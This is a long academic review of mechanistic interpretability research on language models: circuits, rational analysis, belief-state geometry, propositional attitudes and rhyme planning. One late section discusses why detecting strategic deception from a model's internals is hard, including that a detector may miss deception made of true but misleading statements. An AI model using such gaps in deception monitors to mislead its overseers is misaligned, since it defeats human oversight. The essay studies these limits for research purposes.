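Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could do the indirect-object task with all other connections set to zero. To find an alternative, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. With either set, the model chose the right name over the other one every time. One set contained 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of roughly 32,500, and they shared only 96. Two random selections of those sizes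 would share about 46.

As Chen and colleagues found more sets, up to 20, the overlap among them all kept shrinking. One set had only three connections, and they could still find good alternatives after ruling out any one of the three. They conclude that a language model normally contains many independent mechanisms for the same task. They distinguish these from the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads are missing.

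Their own measurements give some reason to doubt that the mechanisms are independent. When they removed only the first set of connections from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the second set remained. Perhaps the second set depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or perhaps other connections interfere with it when the first set is missing. In either case, a set's success with everything else switched off doesn't show that it does the same thing in the intact model.

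The test is also easy to pass, since the right name only has to score higher than one alternative. If three connections can pass it, passing is weak evidence of how the model normally solves the task. The search is flexible in the way Sutter and colleagues' maps are, because it can switch thousands of connections on or off until a combination works.

### Comparing circuits by what they do

Two circuits with different connections may still carry out the same procedure. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using the copying of repeated sequences. They grouped tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data, then ran a standard circuit-finding program separately on each band and on a mixed sample. Three runs per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

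In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by the circuits for most token-frequency bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band also improved performance on the others, and swapping internal activity between bands left the copying intact. Although the circuits looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger, repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

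Finding no difference would mean little if the tests could not detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked the tests on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In the six models where the rules relied on different components, the tests found a difference in function as well as structure. The tests could still have missed very small differences between frequency bands, or differences in the features inside a component.

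These results don't necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' nearly separate circuits, because the two groups asked different questions. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap to find out how different two successful circuits can be, while Bayat Makou and colleagues looked at what an ordinary search returns. The second approach is more relevant to interpreting published circuits. Its results suggest treating the exact list of connections as partly accidental, and relying more on the parts that recur and the operations that different circuits share.

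Describing the operations more coarsely can remove some disagreements, as it did when one description covered both the clock and the pizza, but not all of them. "Add a and b first" and "add b and c first" are both ways of adding three numbers in two steps, yet we can distinguish them with a swap. If we used only the coarser description, we would lose a prediction about what the network does.

### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

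In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to find out whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they alter parts of a model that don't matter to the task, which should produce a variant with the same algorithm. They then check whether the variant's internal activity is more similar to the original's than a second model's is. The score is 0 if the variant's is always more similar, and 1 if it is more similar only half the time, since the two models are then indistinguishable by this measure.

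To check the method on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its members. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of models with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. The scores thus distinguished both the exact program and the broader family.

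On the indirect-object task, comparisons averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two families. Earlier studies had found that each family uses its own circuit consistently. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

The evidence from the hand-written programs is good, but the result for language models has another possible explanation. Models in the same family share much of their design and training, which could make their activity similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also depends on knowing which parts don't matter to the task, and Sun and Toneva identified these using circuits that others had already found. If a task has more than one valid circuit, it also has more than one possible set of variants.

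Sun and Toneva also found that they could not define equivalence sensibly without choosing a level of abstraction. At a coarse level, all four sorting programs are the same algorithm, and at a fine level they are four different algorithms. Their method can compare models only after someone has chosen the level.

### Decompositions for different purposes

Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They give the example of sparse autoencoders, where a feature found with some settings may split into several narrower ones with others. Nothing in the network seems to determine which set of features is correct. Many researchers regard this as a failure to find the real features.

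Williams and colleagues reply that they would judge each way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. One division may be best for controlling the network's outputs and another for detecting deception. They compare this to biology, where researchers don't ask whether an animal really consists of organs, cells or molecules.

Pluralism is a good answer to someone who assumes that a network must have a single correct decomposition, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who anticipated it. They accept that explanations with different purposes or levels of detail can coexist, so they held both fixed and counted only explanations of how the same network computes the same function, in terms of the same kinds of logical operation. Thousands of explanations still met their criteria. Someone who answers them with pluralism is therefore conceding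 that the parts don't determine a unique algorithm.

If two algorithms both pass every swap test in the same network, each correctly describes what happens when someone changes the activity in certain places. The two descriptions concern different changes, so both can be true. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the network's only algorithm. Similarly, many circuits can each compute "exclusive or" when they run alone, and these findings contradict each other only if we claim that the intact network uses just one of the circuits.

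Pluralism doesn't make every description acceptable either. The network that adds three digits might pass the test for more than one algorithm, but it can't pass the test for a + b at a location where swaps give the results that b + c predicts. With a reasonable restriction on the maps, the parts rule out many algorithms, even if several remain.

Choosing among the algorithms that remain requires a reason beyond fit. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly labels as matching. Strictly speaking, the network implements an algorithm that includes this exception. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can call the exception an error only if we give priority to the simpler algorithm without it, which fits slightly less well. We might do so because the simpler algorithm predicts new cases better, or because the larger system tends to correct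 the exception as a mistake.

Two explanations can also be equally good for one purpose but not for another. For example, two circuits may both choose the right name in every test sentence, but predict different answers when a sentence mentions both people twice. Either circuit is adequate for summarising the model's behaviour on the original sentences, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model will make mistakes elsewhere has to run it on the new sentences and see which prediction is right.

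## Explanations that start from the task

If researchers can't tell from a network's parts which algorithm it uses, they can start from the task instead. They work out the best possible solution, then check whether the network behaves as that solution predicts and whether anything inside the network corresponds to it. Marr favoured working in this order.

### Rational analysis

In 1990 John Anderson turned the idea into a method called *rational analysis*. A researcher specifies a system's goal, its environment, and the limits on its computation, then derives the best behaviour under those conditions. The researcher compares this with the system's actual behaviour before asking how the system produces that behaviour.

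Biologists reason in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so biologists could predict without looking inside the birds' brains that they would have good spatial memories. Nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds.

Ku and colleagues want to study language models this way, as one part of a programme that borrows methods from cognitive science for each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, they derive predictions from the training objective and compare a model's answers with ideal ones. For example, judgements of probability should obey these rules:

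P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

GPT-4's judgements systematically break such rules, in much the same pattern as people's. Ku and colleagues think the method is still useful in these cases, because a departure from the ideal shows where a lower-level explanation is needed.

Errors can also suggest what kind of procedure a system uses. Models that process both images and text can easily find an object with a distinctive feature, but when only a combination of features identifies the target, they get worse as the number of other objects grows. They also attach features to the wrong objects, as a person who saw a red square and a blue circle might remember a red circle. Ku and colleagues infer that these models process many objects at once, using representations that share features. Researchers could then look inside the network for where the features get mixed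 up.

### Embers of autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known rational analysis of language models. Autoregression means predicting the next token from the previous ones. Following Anderson, the paper specifies a goal (next-token prediction), an environment (internet text) and a set of limits (those of a neural network). It predicts that a model's accuracy will depend on how probable the task, the output and, to a lesser extent, the input are in ordinary text, even for tasks with a fixed rule, where probability should not matter.

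The prediction about outputs comes from Bayes' rule. The output that is most probable given the input is also the one with the highest value of:

P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model had learned the rule perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output except the right one, and the second factor couldn't change the answer. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose its first factor is 0.9 for the right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. If the right answer is an odd string of words and the wrong one is a common phrase, the second factor might be 0.001 for the right answer and 0.1 for the wrong one. The products are 0.0009 and 0.005, so the wrong answer has the higher score. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it computed these two factors, not that it actually does.

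They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is just as simple but about 60 times rarer, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded it much less accurately. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

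McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the output by taking sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffling the words. The table gives some of GPT-4's results, including one that Ku and colleagues report for counting letters.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, probable case | Accuracy, improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Output | 51% | 13% |
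| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters (30 or 29) | Output | 97% | 17% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task variant | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words, so it was not failing because tokens hide their letters.

These results don't all support the theory equally. Almost any account of learning predicts that a network will do better on tasks it has practised more. The effect of the output is better evidence, because it follows from the Bayesian argument, and someone who knows a cipher's rule would not expect it.

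Models later than GPT-4 receive further training in step-by-step reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early example, OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable outputs to 92 per cent for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but returned on harder tasks. For instance, o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

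o1 also produced more hidden reasoning tokens for some rare tasks. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters. This is suggestive, although Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a longer trace doesn't necessarily mean that a model used a different mechanism.

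*Strategy-Induct* (2026) returned to shift ciphers with a method that writes instructions for a model to follow. The instructions helped most with the rarer shifts, perhaps because they reminded the models to continue from A after reaching Z. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini on its low setting. Those models therefore still made errors on rare shifts, but this result doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do.

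### In-context learning as inference

The training task can also explain what models do well. Olsson and colleagues linked in-context learning to induction heads, but Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained it without mentioning any component. They start from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. A model predicts the later parts of a document better if it works out what the whole document has in common, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. A prompt containing several examples of a task also has something in common throughout, so the same inference applies:

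P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the possible concepts. Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset with this structure, and both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned in context after training on it. They also showed some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. Because the account covers networks of different designs, it can't depend on induction heads, but for the same reason it doesn't explain how a transformer makes the inference.

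A small example shows the whole calculation. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. After one head, the belief that it is the first coin should be:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The chance of another head is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.77.

| Tosses so far | Belief in the first coin | Predicted chance of heads |
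|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Head | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Head, head | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Head, tail | 0.36 | 0.45 |

A network that has learned about the two coins can make these predictions without changing any weights, because all the new information is in the prompt.

A network's predictions also depend on which coins it treats as possible. Suppose a new coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. If the network treats only the two training coins as possible, it should predict heads with probability 0.2, as for the second coin, because that coin is more likely than the first to produce an even split. If it treats coins with any bias as possible, it should predict heads with probability about 0.5.

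Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this kind of choice between memorising and generalising. They treated a model's strategy as the best adaptation to its data, given its objective and computational limits. The resulting theory predicted behaviour throughout training without access to the weights. It also needed assumptions about how networks learn, so the training task was only part of the explanation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to large models. It uses one Bayesian model to describe both learning from a prompt and *steering*, in which researchers change a network's behaviour by altering its activations.

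### Finding the predicted beliefs

A network could make the right predictions about the coins without storing anything like the figure 0.82. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first worked out what a network should store and then looked for it. Their data came from *hidden Markov models*, which produce tokens while moving between hidden states with fixed probabilities. A *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. The term doesn't imply that a network believes anything in the ordinary sense.

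If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T is the table of transition probabilities for the token that has just appeared, then:

new belief = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

The coins are a simple case in which the hidden state, the choice of coin, never changes. With three hidden states, one can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale.

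Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3. They used linear regression to predict the optimal belief from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and the predictions formed the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each went with the wrong input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't simply a product of the architecture or the regression.

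But the network might store only its prediction for the next token. In the coin example, the chance of heads is always 0.2 plus 0.7 times the belief in the first coin, so a regression that can recover one can recover the other. Mess3 has the same problem.

Separating the two requires a source in which different beliefs lead to the same prediction. Shai and colleagues describe one that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). Someone who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, because either digit they saw might have been the random one. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, but they should make different predictions about the digit after that.

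Shai and colleagues tested a transformer trained on a related source, whose 36 belief states often give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the optimal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all the layers. This fits the theory, since the final layer only has to predict the next token and can drop distinctions between beliefs that don't affect that prediction.

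These networks were small and were trained only on such sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the 40 themselves, so the language models are unlikely to have been trained on them. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the optimal beliefs with an R² of between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores come from 4,000 positions that were not used to train the probes, and probes trained on shuffled beliefs failed. Both checks matter because each probe was trained on 1,000 positions and the main model has 4,096 numbers at each position, so a probe can easily overfit.

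Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, so the result doesn't show that language models track beliefs about every source. The models' predictions were also worse than their activations would have allowed. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, although its intermediate layers often contained the information for better predictions.

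### Predicting the stages of learning

A hidden Markov model with a few states is a poor model of grammar. "I saw him with the binoculars" has two structures, and to predict later words a reader may have to decide which is right. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) studied this problem with an artificial grammar. Each sentence begins as one symbol, which expands into two or three others, and so on through three levels. The transformer receives every token except the last, which it has to predict.

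The optimal method is the *inside-outside algorithm*. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens and computes how probable each stretch of tokens would be if it came from a particular hidden symbol. The outside pass works down and uses the rest of the sentence to correct groupings that looked right only locally. The algorithm gives the same answer as considering all 1,872 possible tree shapes one by one, but with far less computation.

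Parley calculated the loss that a network should reach if it has learned only part of the grammar. With eight symbols at each level and a quarter of all combinations allowed, a network that uses only the last two visible tokens should have a loss of about:

ln 2 + 0.75 × ln 2 = 1.21

The first term remains because about two tokens could complete the group. The second is the extra loss from not knowing whether the missing token completes a pair or a triple. Once the network can recognise the preceding triple, the second term disappears and the loss should fall to 0.69.

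The measured losses did fall in stages like these. At each stage, a probe became able to recover the hidden symbol that the next improvement required. In the fully trained network, the most abstract symbol became readable around the middle layer, and the later layers refined the prediction. In a network trained on sentences with only one tree shape, each layer instead reached the best prediction for one more level of the grammar.

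Parley's results are evidence about the algorithm as well as the function, because a network that tried every tree shape would not need to split the work into two phases. But gathering information and then using it is a very general pattern that other procedures might also produce. Also, the evidence about the network's interior comes from probes, which can't show that later layers use the symbols the probes recover.

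### What a training objective leaves out

Ku and colleagues write that we understand the function a model is optimised to perform well, because people define it in the training objective. This reasoning is incomplete, because the objective, like Lillicrap and Kording's recipe, leaves out the data. The loss formula would be the same for any pair of coins, so it doesn't include the values 0.9 and 0.2, which are specific to these two. Xie and colleagues come closer to Marr's "why", because they cite a property of documents, their coherence, that makes the inference useful.

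The objective may not determine what a network computes. A network that has memorized two particular coins and one that allows for any coin might score almost equally well on a long run of training tosses, but make different predictions for a new coin.

Later training also changes the task. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, out of their analysis because they conjectured that the much longer training on next-token prediction mattered more. After testing o1, they concluded that a full analysis must include every kind of optimisation a system has been through. That is surely right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They had noted that o1 might lose its sensitivity to probability because of its new objective, or keep it because of the old one, so either result would have fitted the theory. A stricter version of the theory would predict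 how quickly the sensitivity declines as reasoning training continues.

McClelland and colleagues' doubt, that many aspects of behaviour may have no functional explanation, is harder to answer. Any well-defined source of data has a best possible predictor, but that predictor need not have a short description. Shai and colleagues, like Parley, built a compact structure into their data, so the networks had one to learn. Balcells and colleagues used language models trained on ordinary text, but tested them on sequences from sources with a similarly compact structure. Nobody can write down the hidden states of English. One of McCoy and colleagues' tasks was to give the birthdays of public figures, and the only way to specify that function is to list each person's birthday. Rational analysis is therefore likely to explain some capacities of a language model much better than others.

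### When a probability stands in for a theory

A model's probabilities can look like a computational-level theory even when nobody has specified the function that produces them. Psychologists who study reading use *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. They propose that words with higher surprisal take more effort to read, and many now take the probabilities from language models. Some see it as an advantage that the measure doesn't depend on how a system represents a sentence.

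Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that a computational-level theory must specify what is computed and why that suits the system. They compared three small language models on sentences that people had also completed. The final probabilities from two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, correlated at 0.92. But when the researchers converted each layer's activations into a provisional prediction, Pythia's early layers mostly gave fragments of code and punctuation, whereas GPT-2's gave common words.

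Part of this difference may come from the method, which reads the early layers as if they were the last. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to turn its final activity into predictions, while Pythia uses two separate tables. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think this explains Pythia's low start. Two models can also compute the same function in different ways without counting against a computational-level theory, since Marr's scheme allows for multiple realisation.

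Shah and colleagues' better argument is that a measure can fit the data closely and still explain little. In one popular collection of reading times, the times had been shifted by one word from the start, and its maintainers announced the error only in 2025. Researchers had already used surprisal successfully on these data. If a measure of the effort needed for one word also fits the time readers spent on its neighbour, the fit alone can't show that the theory is right. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in their design, their training or which parts have been removed, to find out which features a good fit requires.

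The belief-state studies avoid this problem because their theory specifies the hidden states, the rule for updating beliefs, and the prediction that follows from each belief. Researchers can therefore test more than the final probabilities.

### Connecting the theory to a circuit

If a network uses a belief, changing the belief should change the prediction by an amount the theory gives in advance. Suppose a network has seen one head, and a researcher replaces its representation of the belief with the one it forms after one tail. The belief in the first coin should fall from 0.82 to 0.11, and the predicted chance of heads from 0.77 to 0.28. An equal mixture of the two beliefs should give a chance of 0.53. Predictions that differ from these values would count against the theory, whereas an ablation only shows that performance gets worse.

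*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on transformers that track the beliefs of interacting agents. After the replacement, the transformer predicted the next token of the alternative sequence almost as well as the unaltered transformer predicted that of its own sequence. Results from mixing true and alternative beliefs in different proportions indicated that the transformer had learned a general relation between beliefs and predictions rather than a set of separate cases.

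Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the language models by inserting beliefs. The models still predicted well when the inserted belief was appropriate, but did much worse when it was unrelated to the sequence. In causal abstraction terms, these are swap tests. They are stricter than many because the researchers derived the variable from the task before fitting the map, and used a linear map.

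*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets further requirements for claiming that a network has discrete states. The proposed states must follow one another with the right probabilities in new sequences, and changing a state must have the effect expected of that particular state. The method also compares the trained network with an untrained one, which is sensible because Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps fitted networks with random weights so well.

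To explain how the network computes a belief, researchers still have to identify the components that do it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) does this for a small transformer. The exact rule for updating the belief processes one token at a time, multiplying and rescaling the belief at each step. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. In this network, each contribution pushes the belief towards one corner of the triangle, and the head gives less weight to tokens further back.

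The resulting intermediate pattern is a fractal that differs markedly from the optimal one, though the final layer's pattern matches it. Bayes' rule alone would not have predicted the intermediate pattern. From the weights alone, researchers could have found three clusters of vectors but not that they stand for hidden states. They need the computational theory to know what the vectors represent, and the circuit to explain why the network departs from that theory before the final layer.

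## From circuits to beliefs, plans and other cognitive states

The belief states that researchers recovered from transformers have an exact mathematical definition. Researchers also write that a language model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, plans a rhyme or understands arithmetic, but these uses of "believes", "plans" and "understands" have no agreed mathematical definition. Swapping or ablating a component shows only that it affects some output. To show that the model has a belief, researchers must also show that the component represents something and that the model as a whole has a particular attitude to that content.

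### What makes an activation a representation

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings to distinguish carrying information about something from representing it. A tree's rings carry information about its age because the two vary together, but the tree doesn't use that information. Similarly, a probe (a classifier trained on a network's activations) can recover facts that the network never uses.

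Only the vehicle of a representation, the pattern itself, has effects inside the network. The content explains why those effects suit the task. Williams and colleagues note that this distinction separates the question of which contents models learn to represent, such as facts about the user, from the question of which patterns serve as vehicles, such as single neurons or directions across many neurons. Researchers can locate a vehicle by ablation without learning its content.

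Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. Her example is a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone might explain the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This assumes that some pattern in the network represents parts of speech, which requires three things:

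- *Information.* The pattern varies with the part of speech, so a probe can read it off.
- *Use.* The later layers rely on that information to do the task. If a researcher removes it and leaves the rest of the activation alone, performance should get worse.
- *Misrepresentation.* The pattern can be wrong. For this sentence it should indicate a verb, and changing it to indicate a noun should tend to correct the model's judgement.

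The philosopher Shea's theory of representation explains why use matters. He defines a representation as an internal state that has a relation to the world the system can exploit, such as correlation, and that takes part in internal processes serving some task. Natural selection or learning makes such systems common. For a trained network, the relevant process is presumably training, but Harding points out that language models go through several kinds of training with different objectives. So it is not obvious which task determines what a state represents.

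Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success. For example, a fuel gauge that always reads slightly low is never accurate, but a driver who relies on it won't run out of petrol. So the accuracy of a representation doesn't by itself explain whether the system using it succeeds or fails. This is a fair objection to making misrepresentation part of the definition. But the condition is still useful as a test, because if a researcher can't say when a feature would be wrong, no experiment could contradict the content they attribute to it.

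These conditions matter for explanation at Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. Harding observes that if language models turned out not to represent linguistic properties, we could still explain them by their inputs and outputs or by the movement of points in a high-dimensional space, but not by an algorithm.

### From contents to attitudes

Harding restricts her conditions to parts of a system. If a component represents a word as a noun, it doesn't follow that the whole model believes the word is a noun. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) considers the whole system in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He wants researchers to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case.

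To attribute a belief or plan to a model, researchers need to know more than which concepts are active. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when they know the whole proposition, they also need to know how the model is using it, because a model that represents an earthquake may be predicting one, aiming to cause one or only considering what would follow from one.

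Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. He takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and desires. This is only a thought experiment for people, but we already have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network. We still lack a complete theory for deriving beliefs from them.

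Existing theories of cognitive states mostly rely on what causes a state, what the state causes, or both. *Causal tracing* relies almost entirely on what the state causes. It is a form of patching in which researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" and then restore the original ones piece by piece, to see which bring back the answer "Paris". They can also retrain the layer they find so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model will then advise someone who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could answer both prompts, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief, perhaps a link from the tower's name to a city.

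A network trained on the board game Othello provides better evidence. Researchers could use probes to decode from its activations whether a given square, such as e4, held a black tile. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output changed to "white", the network chose moves that suited a white tile on that square. These results meet the conditions of information and use, and the content, that e4 is black, has the form of a proposition. The attitude is less clear. The network uses board positions only to choose moves, so the experiment could hardly distinguish believing the proposition from supposing it.

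Researchers also have to think of each proposition in advance and use a separate probe for it. Later work partly avoids this by finding names and countries separately and then detecting which are bound together. This recovers facts such as "Greg lives in Italy." Chalmers considers this suggestive but still far from an open-ended log.

He sidesteps the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing *generalized* attitudes. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. This makes the project easier to start, but it also makes it easier to overstate the results, because a reader may take "goal" to mean much more than it does for a thermostat.

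### Why "deceives" may not match any one state

*Defining Strategic Deception* (Thormann, 2026) contrasts two accounts of belief. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role, such as tracking the truth. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it best explains or predicts what we observe. On the second account, a system might have a belief even if no part of the system stores it.

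The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the best-known version of interpretationism. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as an agent that does what it should do given its beliefs and desires. The last approach is the intentional stance, and we can take it toward anything. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that we learn nothing new about a hammer this way, because its design already explains how it works, and argues that the stance is useful for language models because their outputs resemble people's. The stance describes a system in much the same terms as Newell's knowledge level and leaves open what goes on inside.

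Suppose we say that a chess program knows one move is better than another. If the program searches a tree of possible continuations, this may be a perfectly good description, and yet no variable holds that piece of knowledge before the search has run. Lewis Smith and Eleni Angelou use this example to cast doubt on attempts to detect deception from a model's internals. Smith and Angelou (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, accept that a simple match sometimes exists. For instance, researchers have found a direction in activation space that reliably makes models refuse requests. But they describe several ways in which a state such as deceiving could lack a counterpart of its own:

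- It may consist of simpler states, each with its own counterpart.
- The network may have several overlapping mechanisms for it, and use different ones depending on how someone phrases a question.
- It may emerge from many simple operations, much as stable moving shapes emerge in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

In the last case, they write, looking for the state inside the algorithm might even be what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. Ryle's example was a visitor who sees all the buildings of a university and then asks where the university is. A reader commented on the post that this goes too far, because some studies have already used a model's internals to detect that it was saying something other than what it believed. Both sides can be right, since a detector may work well for plain false statements and still miss a deception that consists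 of true statements chosen to mislead.

Smith and Angelou stress that strategic deception depends on what a model would do if the facts were different. A model trained always to say the sky is green isn't deceiving anyone, since it would say so whatever it represented about the sky or the listener. They therefore suggest looking for the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling the user's beliefs, and testing each separately. This seems sensible, although finding all the abilities would show only that a model could deceive.

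Interventions alone may not be enough to identify even simple attitudes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* examines a rule that counts a state as a belief, a desire or an intention if it has exactly one of three characteristic sets of functions. The paper argues that ecological worries, about whether experimental results carry over to ordinary conditions, undermine the tools researchers would use to apply the rule, so they also need evidence from behaviour.

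### Planning a rhyme

The clearest case of something like a plan comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

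When they then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. One line that had ended in "night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the couplet about the carrot, intervening at positions other than the line break had no effect.

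The result meets Harding's condition of use very well. It also gives some evidence of information, since the features correspond to particular words. The "green" feature, for example, is active on that word in many contexts, even when it's misspelt. Misrepresentation is harder to apply, because a plan isn't true or false. Error corresponds instead to failure, when the feature is active but the line ends with a different word. This happened in 30 per cent of the insertions, though some of those may only show that the insertion was too weak. Failures without interference would be better evidence.

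Calling the "rabbit" features a plan explains more of the line than calling them, as a sceptic might, a bias set at the line break that makes "rabbit" more likely later on. Both descriptions account for the last word, but the plan description also predicts that the model will pick intermediate words that lead up to it. The experiments confirmed this prediction. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped the model choose "like" several words earlier.

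"Plan" can also mean more than this. A person who plans a line may imagine two endings, judge which line would be better, and change course if neither works. Two candidate endings were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the experiments don't show that it compared the lines they would lead to. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several other language models and reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku, so the finding doesn't seem to be limited to one model.

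### Activity in populations

The planning experiment combines two ways of explaining cognition. The features are patterns across many units, while the circuit shows how one feature influences another. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer argue that neuroscientists should treat the patterns as more fundamental. They call the usual approach *Sherringtonian*, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington. It explains cognition by signals passing between particular neurons along particular connections. The alternative, which they call *Hopfieldian* after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the space of possible activity in a population of neurons, and by movement within that space or transformations between such spaces.

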